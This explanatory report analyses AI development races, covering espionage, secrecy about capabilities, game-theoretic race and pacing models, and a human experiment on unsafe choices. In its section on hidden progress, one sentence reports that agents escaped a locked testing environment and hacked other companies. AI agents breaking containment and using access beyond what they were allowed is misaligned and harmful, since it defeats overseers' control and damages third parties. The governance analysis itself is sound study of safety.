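One argument for tight security is that a developer well ahead of its rivals has time to work on making its system safe. Spying shortens that lead and makes the competitors more hostile to one another. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* therefore suggests that people worried about AI safety might oppose espionage even if they don't care which laboratory wins.

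Commey has a formula for a similar problem, the chance that defenders deploy their protections before attackers get a substitute. It can be adapted to a leader that needs to finish its safety work before rivals get its method. If the leader finishes at a rate of μ per year and the secret gets out at a rate of λ, the chance that it finishes in time is

μ / (μ + λ).

Suppose the safety work takes a year on average, so that μ = 1. The results depend on how close rivals are to finding the method without stealing it (the rates are invented):

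| | Rate of theft | Rate of all other routes | Chance of finishing in time | Chance if security stops all theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals are close to the idea | 1.5 | 1.5 | 25% | 40% |
| Nobody else is close | 2 | 0.1 | 32% | 91% |

Security helps only modestly when rivals would soon have the idea anyway, but it can make an enormous difference when nobody else is close. However, keeping a secret longer also gives an overhang more time to grow. The calculation also assumes that the leader uses its lead to work on safety, which a company under commercial pressure may not do.

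Security measures can also do harm. Strict vetting may drive away the conscientious researchers whom a careful laboratory most needs, and they may go to a less careful one. In the 1950s the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket engineer, on unproven suspicions of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice faults that an AI system's makers have missed, and secrecy rules tend to stay in force after the reasons for them are gone.

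A leading developer that doesn't know its breakthrough has been stolen may slow down to do safety work, thinking it has more time than it does. A commenter on *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* pointed out that even with perfect security, no developer would know it was ahead, because none could see what the others were doing. The commenter thought a cautious laboratory would then assume that its rivals were at least as far along, and would spend as little time on safety as it could justify.

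## How knowledge of rivals' progress changes the risks developers take

A lead gives a developer time for safety work, and Bostrom argues that sharing techniques takes that time away. If developers all have the same algorithms, or even the same source code, they differ mainly in computing power and data. More of them end up near the frontier, and the leader can't slow down as much without losing its lead.

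Some safety work may be possible only when a system is almost finished. Bostrom's example is a control method that takes six months to design, build and test after the rest of the AI works. A developer with a year's lead can stop for six months and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would lose first place, possibly to somebody less careful. If enough developers are close behind, at least one of them will probably go ahead without safeguards, and a large group will find it harder to agree that nobody should.

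Safety measures may also reduce performance. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, which only a developer far ahead could accept. The invented laboratories Alder and Birch show the effect of a smaller handicap. If Birch finds the tenfold method and keeps it secret, it leads by 4,000 to 100, and a safety measure that cuts its performance by nine-tenths still leaves it ahead by 400 to 100. If Birch publishes the method, Alder's score rises to 1,000, and the same safety measure puts Birch behind. Bostrom adds that the sacrifice might last only until researchers find a safety method that reduces performance less, or until the leader arranges a global agreement.

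The argument works less well when the developer that is behind has the secret. If Alder finds the method and says nothing, it overtakes Birch but leads by a smaller margin than Birch did, so the race is closer than before. Bostrom himself expects breakthroughs in a secretive field to be "lumpy" and local, so they could erase a lead as easily as extend it.

Secrecy about techniques may create a lead, but secrecy about capabilities can hide it from the leader.

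### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how knowledge of capabilities affects safety. In the model, teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

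A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Teams' capabilities are random and spread evenly between 0 and µ. Full precautions lower a team's score by one point, so µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. At µ = 0.5, the weakest possible team can match the strongest by dropping half its precautions. At µ = 10, skipping precautions rarely changes which team wins.

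Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se to the team. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

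se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

If each team knows only its own capability, x, a strong team has more to lose by cutting corners because it would probably win without doing so. The same kind of balancing gives

s = x/(en − e + 1).

Strong teams are careful and weak teams are reckless. The strongest team still wins, so a disaster is most likely when every team is weak.

If everybody knows everything, the result depends on Δ, the gap between the two most capable teams. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the runner-up must reduce its own safety below s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability just under s − Δ. By staying behind, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking stops being worthwhile once es is no larger than Δ, so the leader can settle at

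s = Δ/e.

None of these safety levels can exceed 1. Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives the probability of disaster:

| What the teams know | Winner's safety | Probability of disaster | Holds up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) | µ = en |
| Only their own | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] | µ = en − e + 1 |
| Everybody's | Δ/e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] | µ = e |

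For larger values of µ, some or all winners take full precautions. The risk is then zero if nobody knows anything, and (en − e + 1)^n / [(n + 1)µ^n] with private knowledge. With public knowledge, the formula in the table needs an extra term, (µ − e)^(n+1) / [e(n + 1)µ^n].

### When hiding capabilities makes the race safer

The formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity e | Capability range µ | Unknown | Private | Public |
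|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.19 |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but it would be hard to adopt as a policy. Armstrong and colleagues defend the scenario as a fair description of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. A company that has trained a series of working models knows much more about its own capability than those organisations did.

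The more practical comparison is between private and public knowledge, and either can lead the leader to take more precautions. Take e = 1 and µ = 2, and suppose the two teams' capabilities are 1.5 and 1.4. With private knowledge, the leader thinks it will probably win and chooses a safety level of 0.75. With public knowledge, it sees that its rival is only 0.1 behind and cuts its safety level to 0.1. If the capabilities are 1.8 and 0.5 instead, public knowledge helps a little. The leader sees that its rival can't catch up and takes full precautions, while with private knowledge it would have chosen 0.9.

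On average, at these settings, public knowledge does more harm in close races than good in lopsided ones. Secrecy has a larger advantage when skill matters more. Private knowledge is dangerous only if both teams are weak, while public knowledge is dangerous whenever they are close, which happens more often. At e = 1, doubling µ from 4 to 8 cuts the risk from 8% to 2% with private knowledge, but only from 23% to 12% with public knowledge.

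Public knowledge of capabilities is safer when cutting corners on safety is effective and teams don't much mind losing. A runner-up that can see it is behind gives up, so the leader can take more care over safety. If capabilities are hidden, neither team learns that it could stop competing. For two teams with an enmity (e) below 1, public knowledge is safer whenever µ, the importance of capability relative to cutting corners, is no larger than e.

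Bostrom later cited the model in a footnote as showing that transparency about capabilities would, in expectation, make the race worse. That holds only for some values of µ and e, and nobody has measured either for AI developers.

### How shared techniques narrow the race

The model has no separate term for shared techniques, but a smaller µ can represent them, since developers who use the same algorithms should be closer in capability. For two teams with public knowledge and e = 1, halving µ from 2 to 1 raises the risk from 0.42 to 0.67. Hiding capabilities at µ = 2 lowers the risk only from 0.42 to 0.33. In this example, sharing techniques, which Bostrom worries about, affects the risk more than whether rivals can see each other's progress.

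Sharing might also reduce enmity (e). Bostrom suggests that developers who expect to share in the benefits of AI even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety. Armstrong and colleagues recommend sharing discoveries and merging projects to build trust, and warn that secrecy can hinder such agreements. With public knowledge, the risk depends only on the ratio of µ to e, so if sharing techniques halved both, the risk would stay at 0.42.

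Publication can also bring in new competitors. At an enmity of 1 and µ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0.42 to 0.67 with public knowledge, and from 0.33 to 0.67 with private knowledge. With five teams, then, it hardly matters whether they know each other's progress. Extra teams make the race safer only when knowledge is private and µ is large, because then only weak teams take risks and the best of five is unlikely to be weak. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams with private knowledge are safer than two once µ exceeds about 3.8.

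Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about crowding from a different starting point. In their model, firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and a disaster becomes more likely. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off overall.

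Close races aren't always the most dangerous, though. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy technologies before learning how to make them safe, finds that a laggard holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, provided the two sides are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable. When enmity is high, a larger gap can raise the risk, because a desperate laggard may use the technology anyway. Bostrom's argument is about what a leader can do when comfortably ahead, and doesn't cover desperate laggards.

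### What changes when the leader can lose

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Research is less predictable than that. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. Each state's performance k is its capability minus its safety, as before, but state 1 now wins with probability

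e^(m·k₁) / [e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)],

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not enmity. The number m is the *decisiveness* of the race. At m = 0, the winner is a matter of pure chance. A state whose performance is 0.2 better than its rival's wins 60% of the time at m = 2, 77% at m = 6 and 98% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the race turns into the 2013 model.

Luck makes cutting corners less attractive because a small gain in performance no longer guarantees victory. When capabilities are unknown or private, any nonzero risk of disaster rises with decisiveness, the degree to which performance rather than luck determines the winner. When capabilities are public, the proof covers only the extremes of decisiveness, but simulations show the risk rising steeply as decisiveness increases, then falling slightly at very high values.

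Luck also changes which kind of knowledge is safer. At an enmity of 0.9 and µ = 1.44, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when m is above 6 and safer when it is below. Two states that know they are close take much more care as m falls, because skimping on safety no longer decides who wins. With private knowledge, their caution increases more slowly. A state that knows it is weak keeps taking risks in the hope of beating a rival whose capability it doesn't know, and it sometimes wins by luck.

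The advantage of secrecy above m = 6 eventually disappears. At the same settings, the 2013 formulas, which leave out luck, give a risk of about 49% whether knowledge is private or public. Emery-Xu and colleagues happened to choose values almost exactly where the two risks are equal in the older model.

The newer model also corrects an odd feature of the 2013 model. When µ is 0.5, the 2013 formula for private knowledge gives a risk of about 0.67 even as enmity falls to zero, when no team has reason to care who wins. The corresponding formula in the newer model gives full safety at that limit if luck plays any part in the race. The high risks under private knowledge at low enmity in the earlier table therefore depend heavily on the assumption that even the smallest lead decides the race.

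According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, decisiveness tends to be high when a technology builds on an existing one, because developers know how effort turns into results, and low when they are still searching through a wide range of ideas for one that works. Scaling up today's language models looks like a decisive race, in which hiding capabilities could make developers more careful. Searching for the missing idea behind a new kind of AI looks less decisive, and for such races the model predicts less risk when capabilities are public. But a search can become decisive very quickly once somebody finds the idea.

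The newer model also lets the loser cause harm. In reality, a laboratory that comes second still trains, tests and runs its own systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the winner's precautions a weight γ, between 0.5 and 1, and the loser's precautions the remaining weight, so that

overall safety = γ × winner's safety + (1 − γ) × loser's safety.

For example, if the winner's safety is 0.8 with a weight (γ) of 0.75, and the loser's is 0.4 with the remaining weight of 0.25, overall safety is 0.7. Risk rises with the loser's share, whatever the states know, partly because the loser is usually weaker and less careful. Each state also gains less from its own precautions when some of the danger comes from its rival, so it takes fewer. When capabilities are unknown and enmity is 0.9, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 cuts the level of safety states choose by 45%, unless full safety was already feasible.

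In both models, developers choose only once. In later ones, such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), they respond to one another over time. The two earlier models also take what rivals know as given, whereas real developers decide what to reveal. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models one such decision. None of the information scenarios exactly matches the situation of AI companies, which can test a rival's released AI models but not its internal ones.

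### Missiles, satellites and bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical races. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", but the Soviet Union didn't show what it had. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when it learned that the estimates were wrong, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The United States had over 1,000 by 1965.

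The case shows how hidden capabilities can make a country wrongly believe it is behind. It is less informative about safety, because the American response was mainly to build more missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish that sort of arms race from a race to develop a new technology.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in October 1957, as an example of a close race in which each side could see the other's progress. President Eisenhower had given the speed of the American programme low priority until the launch, and the United States put up its own satellite four months later. The researchers contrast this with South Africa, which assembled a nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had several more by 1990, without setting off a race with its rivals. These comparisons fit their model well, but are a weak test of it because the cases were selected as illustrations.

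The atomic bomb is a more useful example because decisiveness changed during the race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, American and British scientists had narrowed the range enough to forecast how long the work would take. Spending on the Manhattan Project then rose to 0.4% of American economic output in 1944. The project went ahead with the first test even though Edward Teller, one of its physicists, had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

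This roughly fits the prediction that states take more risks as a race becomes more decisive. However, the physicists had calculated that the atmosphere was very unlikely to ignite, so they hadn't ignored the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the open publication of fission research in the early years as a sign that scientists felt little pressure to race, but Szilard was already trying to stop publication in early 1939, when nobody knew whether a bomb was possible.

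### How skipped precautions relate to sudden jumps

In both models, teams' capabilities are fixed from the start, so neither model includes sudden jumps. The disaster is an accident that becomes more likely when a team skips precautions. Finding that secrecy lowers this risk therefore doesn't show that it makes jumps smaller or rarer. Secrecy about capabilities might make developers more careful and still leave the public more surprised when those capabilities are revealed.

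Accidents and jumps are connected, however, partly because expecting a jump can lead developers to take more risks, even if the jump never comes. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state would take few risks to win a race for a slightly better fighter jet, even against a bitter rival, because losing would do it little harm. If developers expect the first powerful AI to give its owner a sudden and lasting lead, coming second seems much worse, which the model represents as higher enmity. For two teams with public capabilities and µ = 0.5, raising enmity from 0.1 to 1 increases the risk of disaster from 0.19 to 0.83.

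A jump can also change the gap between rivals. Suppose a leader is 0.8 ahead, enmity is 1, and both sides know this. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.8. If the runner-up then steals the leader's secret method and narrows the gap to 0.1, the leader's best choice falls to 0.1. Most of the precautions would disappear just as the second developer became more capable. This assumes that the leader knows about the jump; otherwise it would keep its safety level at 0.8 and lose.

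Precautions may also limit the size of a jump. A careful laboratory might double the computing power behind a new method, test the result for dangerous abilities, and then double the computing power again. Reaching 16 times the original amount would take four steps, with a chance to stop after each one. A laboratory in a hurry could go straight to 16 times. The final model might be the same, but its developers would encounter all its new abilities at once and have fewer chances to discover that their safeguards no longer worked.

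### An experiment with 172 pairs of players

People may not behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play an online game in which each player ran a company developing a technology. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions made after the opening round by 338 people in 172 pairs.

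In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the rival did:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split the prize. But winners and tied players could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30% chance.

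Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two hypotheses in advance. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and expected people's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, to predict their choices. The data supported neither. The 60% and 90% groups chose Unsafe almost equally often.

The rules may explain part of this. In a nine-round race against somebody who always chooses Safe, a player who also always chooses Safe gets 9 points from the rounds and half the prize, for a total of 59. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins the whole prize and gets 110.4 points if there is no setback. The chance of a setback is a ninth of the maximum, so the expected payoff is about 99 points in the 90% group and 103 in the 60% group. Raising the maximum therefore has little effect on the expected payoff from choosing Unsafe once, although a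 real rival might retaliate.

The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that players weren't behaving as their original model predicted. Players in that group chose Unsafe somewhat more often than those in the other two. The caption of the paper's main figure reverses this comparison, but the signs in its statistical tables match the direction given here. People seem to respond to risk when the difference is large enough, though less than theory suggests. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main version of the evolutionary model predicts Unsafe play 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had to add a lot of random behaviour to the model to match what people did.

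In exploratory analyses, which the researchers hadn't planned in advance, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round. In the fullest version of the analysis, a rival's Unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a player who had just chosen Safe would reply with Unsafe. Pham and colleagues, who reanalysed the data to compare people with language models, also found that the rival's last choice was the best predictor of what people did next. The language models shared no such pattern.

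Even this result isn't completely secure. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a type of analysis that gives each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play. In that analysis, the effect of the rival's choice was smaller and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the copying may have been counted as part of the baseline, since two players who imitate each other end up behaving alike.

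The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant when the analysis accounted for players' opening moves (p = 0.048) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead seemed slightly more likely to choose it again. Overall, winners chose Unsafe more often than losers, partly because Unsafe moves helped them win.

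Another difference is that a setback in the game hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a disaster in the formal models hurts everyone. Real developers might take more care if they feared a shared catastrophe, or less if most of the harm would fall on outsiders.

Players in all three groups could see their rival's last choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would have taken more or fewer risks if some of that information had been hidden. A direct test would show the rival's progress to some pairs and hide it from others.

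In *Procuring New Ideas*, Bossard, Möller and Roux (2026) studied how contestants' knowledge of a rival's performance affects their investment in new ideas, but they did not study safety. In their model of an innovation contest, if the prize is large, people invest most when they know nothing about the rival's performance. If it is small, they invest most when they know exactly how well the rival is doing. For prizes in between, they invest most when they know only who is ahead. A laboratory experiment supported the theory, although people also behaved in a way that it hadn't predicted. The prize for building the most powerful AI is presumably very large, so under this model secrecy could encourage AI laboratories to look harder for new methods.

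If people in a race mainly copy their rival's last choice, hiding those choices would give them fewer Unsafe moves to copy. It would also stop them from seeing when a rival had chosen Safe, so they would have less reason to choose Safe themselves.

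## Whether developers can hold back when progress is hidden

In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in Davos asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in AI development if every company and country joined. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wanted a slower pace, but said it was very hard to get "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down". Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reported both remarks and called the situation a prisoner's dilemma.

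In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whether or not its rivals do, so learning that a rival has stopped gives it no reason to stop too. Hassabis's answer fits a different problem, in which a company would stop if it knew the others had, but secrecy can prevent it from finding out. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with both problems.

### When everyone can see who has stopped

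Two firms develop a technology at the same fixed speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't restart. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Each year there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, and this risk stays the same or rises as the more advanced firm goes further. Only developing the technology creates the risk, not using it, so once both firms stop, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

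In the simplest version, a firm's own development raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's development lowers them at a rate β. The disaster risk per year, or hazard, is λ. If its rival has already stopped, a firm gains by continuing as long as α exceeds λ. Suppose α is 0.5 a year, and the hazard starts at 0.0625 a year and doubles annually. The hazard reaches 0.5 after three years, and a firm whose rival has stopped should then stop too.

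If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, neither develops past year three in any equilibrium. Suppose both are still developing at that point and one stops. The other sees this and stops too, because the risk now outweighs its own gain. The first firm can predict this, so it knows that stopping won't leave it behind. The firms need no treaty or goodwill, but each must be sure that the other is rational.

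In the simple version, this point is also where a monopolist would stop. With more complicated profits, the two points can differ, and the race ends somewhere between them.

Visibility doesn't give the firms the best result available. If β is 0.25, two firms that develop side by side each gain only 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a year. The hazard reaches that level after two years, and both would then be better off stopping together. But during the third year, either firm would do better still by carrying on after the other had stopped, so they face a prisoner's dilemma that seeing each other's decisions doesn't solve. After year three, each firm wants to stop if the other does, and visibility is enough for them to stop together.

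These results depend on firms being unable to restart once they stop. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could restart, the threat of renewed racing might support an earlier stop, but it might also keep a race going past year three. They also consider a danger that remains after development ends. If that danger is severe but constant, it gives firms no reason to stop, because stopping doesn't make anyone safer.

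### When a stop takes time to notice

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that when one firm stops, its rival notices only after a random delay averaging 1/ω years. A firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped. The first firm to stop loses profits to a rival that is still advancing, and remains exposed to the danger until the rival notices and stops too.

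If the delay is long enough, stopping first never pays. For a constant hazard greater than α, this happens once the average delay exceeds

(λ − α + β) / (rα),

where r is the rate at which firms discount future profits. There is then an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, although there are others in which both stop.

The paper's illustration uses α = 0.5, β = 0.25, a hazard of λ = 1 and a discount rate of r = 0.1, which gives a critical delay of 15 years if time is measured in years. Lowering the hazard to 0.55 and raising the discount rate to 0.3 reduces the critical delay to two years. With these numbers, firms that trust each other to be rational could tolerate a lot of secrecy before endless racing became possible.

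The race still runs too long even if each firm notices sooner that its rival has stopped. The second firm to stop ends up slightly ahead, so each tries to keep going longer than the other. But the second firm gains only the extra progress it makes before it notices that its rival has stopped. Continuing to race harms both firms at a steady rate, so when firms notice quickly, the gain is too small to justify racing for much longer.

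The paper turns this into a limit on the average *overshoot*, the distance that the leading firm goes past the stopping point. With a constant hazard, and writing M for λ + β, the limit is

1/ω + eM / [β(ω − ω₀)], where ω₀ = eM(r + M)/β

and e is 2.718…. The first term is the time the second firm takes to notice the first one's stop. The second term limits how long they spend outwaiting each other. At the paper's illustrative values, the formula gives:

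| Average delay before a stop is noticed | Overshoot is at most, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 15 days |
| 1 week | 5 months |
| More than about 20 days | The formula gives no limit |

These are worst cases over all equilibria, and the true overshoot could be much smaller. In this example, every equilibrium ends in a stop if the average delay is below 15 years, but once the average delay exceeds 20 days, the formula no longer limits how late the stop comes.

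### Why faster news can make restraint harder

The picture is much worse when a firm suspects that its rival will never stop, whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh give each firm some probability p of being rational and otherwise make it race forever. They call p/(1 − p), the odds that a rival is rational, the level of trust. There are three zones:

- With low trust, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
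- With medium trust, two rational firms may both stop at once, or may both race forever. Either is an equilibrium.
- With high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most the square of the ratio between the odds at which this zone begins and the actual odds. Doubling the odds cuts this limit to a quarter.

Two rational firms can both stop on an agreed date, or one can stop first and wait for the other to follow. Faster news makes stopping first safer, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also means that a firm loses less by breaking an agreement and continuing until it sees the other stop, and if both firms do this, neither stops.

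At the paper's illustrative values, a safe joint stop is worth 10 times a firm's current yearly profit, and racing forever is worth 1.18 times. Stopping while the rival races forever is worth only 0.74 times, so a firm that misjudges its rival loses 1.18 − 0.74 = 0.44. With an average delay of a year, a firm that waits for confirmation instead of keeping to an agreed date gets 6.9 if its rival stops, which is 3.1 less than it would get from stopping on time. Keeping to the date is therefore worthwhile if the odds are at least 0.44/3.1, or about 0.14, which is a probability of 12%. The same calculation for other delays gives:

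| Average delay | Value of waiting for confirmation, if the rival stops | Value of stopping first, if the rival is rational | Trust needed to keep an agreed date | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 4.1 | 2.2 | 7% | 30% |
| 1 year | 6.9 | 4.7 | 12% | 11% |
| 6 months | 8.1 | 6.3 | 18% | 8% |

Two rational firms might each think there is an 8.3% chance that the other is rational. If monitoring has an average delay of four years, they can both stop on an agreed date. If the delay is six months, they trust each other just enough for one to stop first. If the delay is one year, neither method works, and they race until disaster. Improving monitoring only enough to cut the delay from four years to one would therefore make the outcome worse.

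The percentages in the example are low because the alternative to a joint stop is so terrible, and nobody has estimated them for AI companies. The guarantee for high trust is also weak. For the two firms in the example, it caps the chance of endless racing at 90% if news takes six months to arrive, and at 30% even if news is instantaneous. It applies only if both firms are actually rational. If either one never stops, the other can't prevent the disaster by stopping.

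### Keeping development in step with safety

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm either develops at full speed or stops for good. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which the same two economists wrote in September 2026, models something closer to *pacing*, which means holding capability growth to a speed that safety work can match. Each firm can choose any speed from 0 to a maximum of 1 and change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

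The danger begins only when the more capable firm passes the threshold, and it may grow as the firm moves further above it. In the earlier model a pause removed the danger at once, but here a firm that pauses above the threshold stays exposed until safety work catches up.

Two firms that start level on the threshold can race at full speed or pace at speed g. Racing adds an extra 1 − g of development a year. Each firm gains α and loses β for every unit that both add, so racing together raises profits faster than pacing by (1 − g)(α − β) a year. But a firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing. Comparing these amounts with the hazard gives three cases:

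| Hazard | What firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Race. They can't pace permanently |
| Between the two | Race or pace |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pace. Racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium |

If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, the table applies to an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard at which racing would be worth the same.

For example, if α = 0.5, β = 0.4, g = 0.5 and the discount rate is 0.2, the two cutoffs are 0.05 and 0.25 a year. At a constant hazard of 0.1, pacing forever is worth 6.67 times a firm's current yearly profit, and racing forever is worth 5 times. Both firms prefer pacing, but they can still get stuck in a race because slowing down alone doesn't make the rival slow down.

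Faster safety work makes pacing easier. If g rises to 0.75, both cutoffs halve, because firms sacrifice less growth by staying on the threshold. If safety work makes almost no progress, the lower cutoff rises to nearly 0.1, and pacing at this hazard is barely possible.

The leader loses its lead under the paper's pacing strategy. A firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader waits or develops only as fast as safety allows. Bostrom, by contrast, argues that a leader can use its lead to do safety work and still finish first.

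The model has no sudden jumps, but its formulas show how one could undermine an agreement. In the worked example, two equally advanced firms will pause to let safety catch up only if they are less than about 14 months of full-speed development above the threshold. Beyond that, the wait is so long and risky that both prefer to race. A breakthrough that suddenly put both firms two years above the threshold would therefore end their restraint when the danger was greatest.

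### The lead a firm can build in secret

The extension of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* to hidden progress is about how AI developers behave when they keep a finished model in-house. It assumes that a firm releases each model a fixed time, L (the *deployment lag*), after finishing it. Each firm knows its own internal capability but sees only what its rival has released.

Suppose both firms have been pacing, and one secretly switches to full speed. Its rival notices only when the first of the faster models comes out, L years later. By then the cheating firm has gained L units of capability and its rival has gained gL, so the lead is

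L(1 − g).

The rival then races as well, but it can't develop any faster than the cheat, so the lead lasts until disaster ends the race. The threat of a race still deters cheating if L is short. In the worked example, with a hazard of 0.1, the value of cheating works out at exactly 5 + L, compared with 6.67 for pacing:

| Deployment lag | Lead when the rival notices (months of full-speed development) | Value of cheating | Value of pacing |
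|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 | 5.25 | 6.67 |
| 1 year | 6 | 6.00 | 6.67 |
| 20 months | 10 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 2 years | 12 | 7.00 | 6.67 |

The firms can keep pacing in this example if the lag is no more than 20 months. The longest workable lag depends heavily on the hazard. It is about four months at a hazard of 0.06 and nearly seven years at 0.2. From 0.25 upwards, pacing can survive any lag, because a race is so dangerous that a firm would rather pace even if its rival didn't. Below 0.05, no lag is short enough. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when developers think the danger is real but modest. (A later section covers how long laboratories actually keep models in-house.)

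A shorter lag makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it, because racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag is. The paper suggests that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before release, for example through evaluators who work inside the company.

The extension makes two assumptions that probably make hidden progress look safer than it is. One is that a model earns no profit and causes no danger until its release. But a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

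The other assumption is that a firm can't exceed the maximum speed, whatever methods it uses. With a lag of six months, a cheat in the worked example builds a lead equal to three months of full-speed development. If a secret method also let it develop ten times as fast, the lead would be 0.5 × (10 − 0.5) = 4.75 years. An algorithmic breakthrough could therefore make even a short lag dangerous to an agreement.

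### Why an earlier model can favour ignorance

In the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams sometimes take more precautions when they can't see each other's capabilities. In both of the newer models, visibility helps, mainly because firms can respond to one another.

Teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so a leader that sees a close rival can't offer to slow down if the rival does, and the rival can't punish the leader for speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh make nearly the same point when they say that questions of observability don't arise in such a model. That is slightly unfair, since Armstrong and colleagues compare three levels of knowledge, but none of their teams can respond to what the others do.

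The models also differ in what firms disclose. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable a rival is. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm learns whether its rival has stopped. A developer could disclose one without the other, for instance by letting inspectors confirm that it has halted a training run without publishing the model's test scores. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* is in between, because firms see each other's released capabilities and can infer from these how fast a rival was moving.

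The firms in *Racing to Ruin* start level and know it, so they can't learn the bad news that the race is close from more openness. Real developers might learn both that and the reassuring news that a rival has slowed down.

AI companies release new systems every few months and react to one another's releases, so the newer models of competition seem more realistic for ordinary progress. The 2013 model fits better if developers expect one last breakthrough to decide the race before anyone can respond, because the threat of a future race would then no longer deter cheating.

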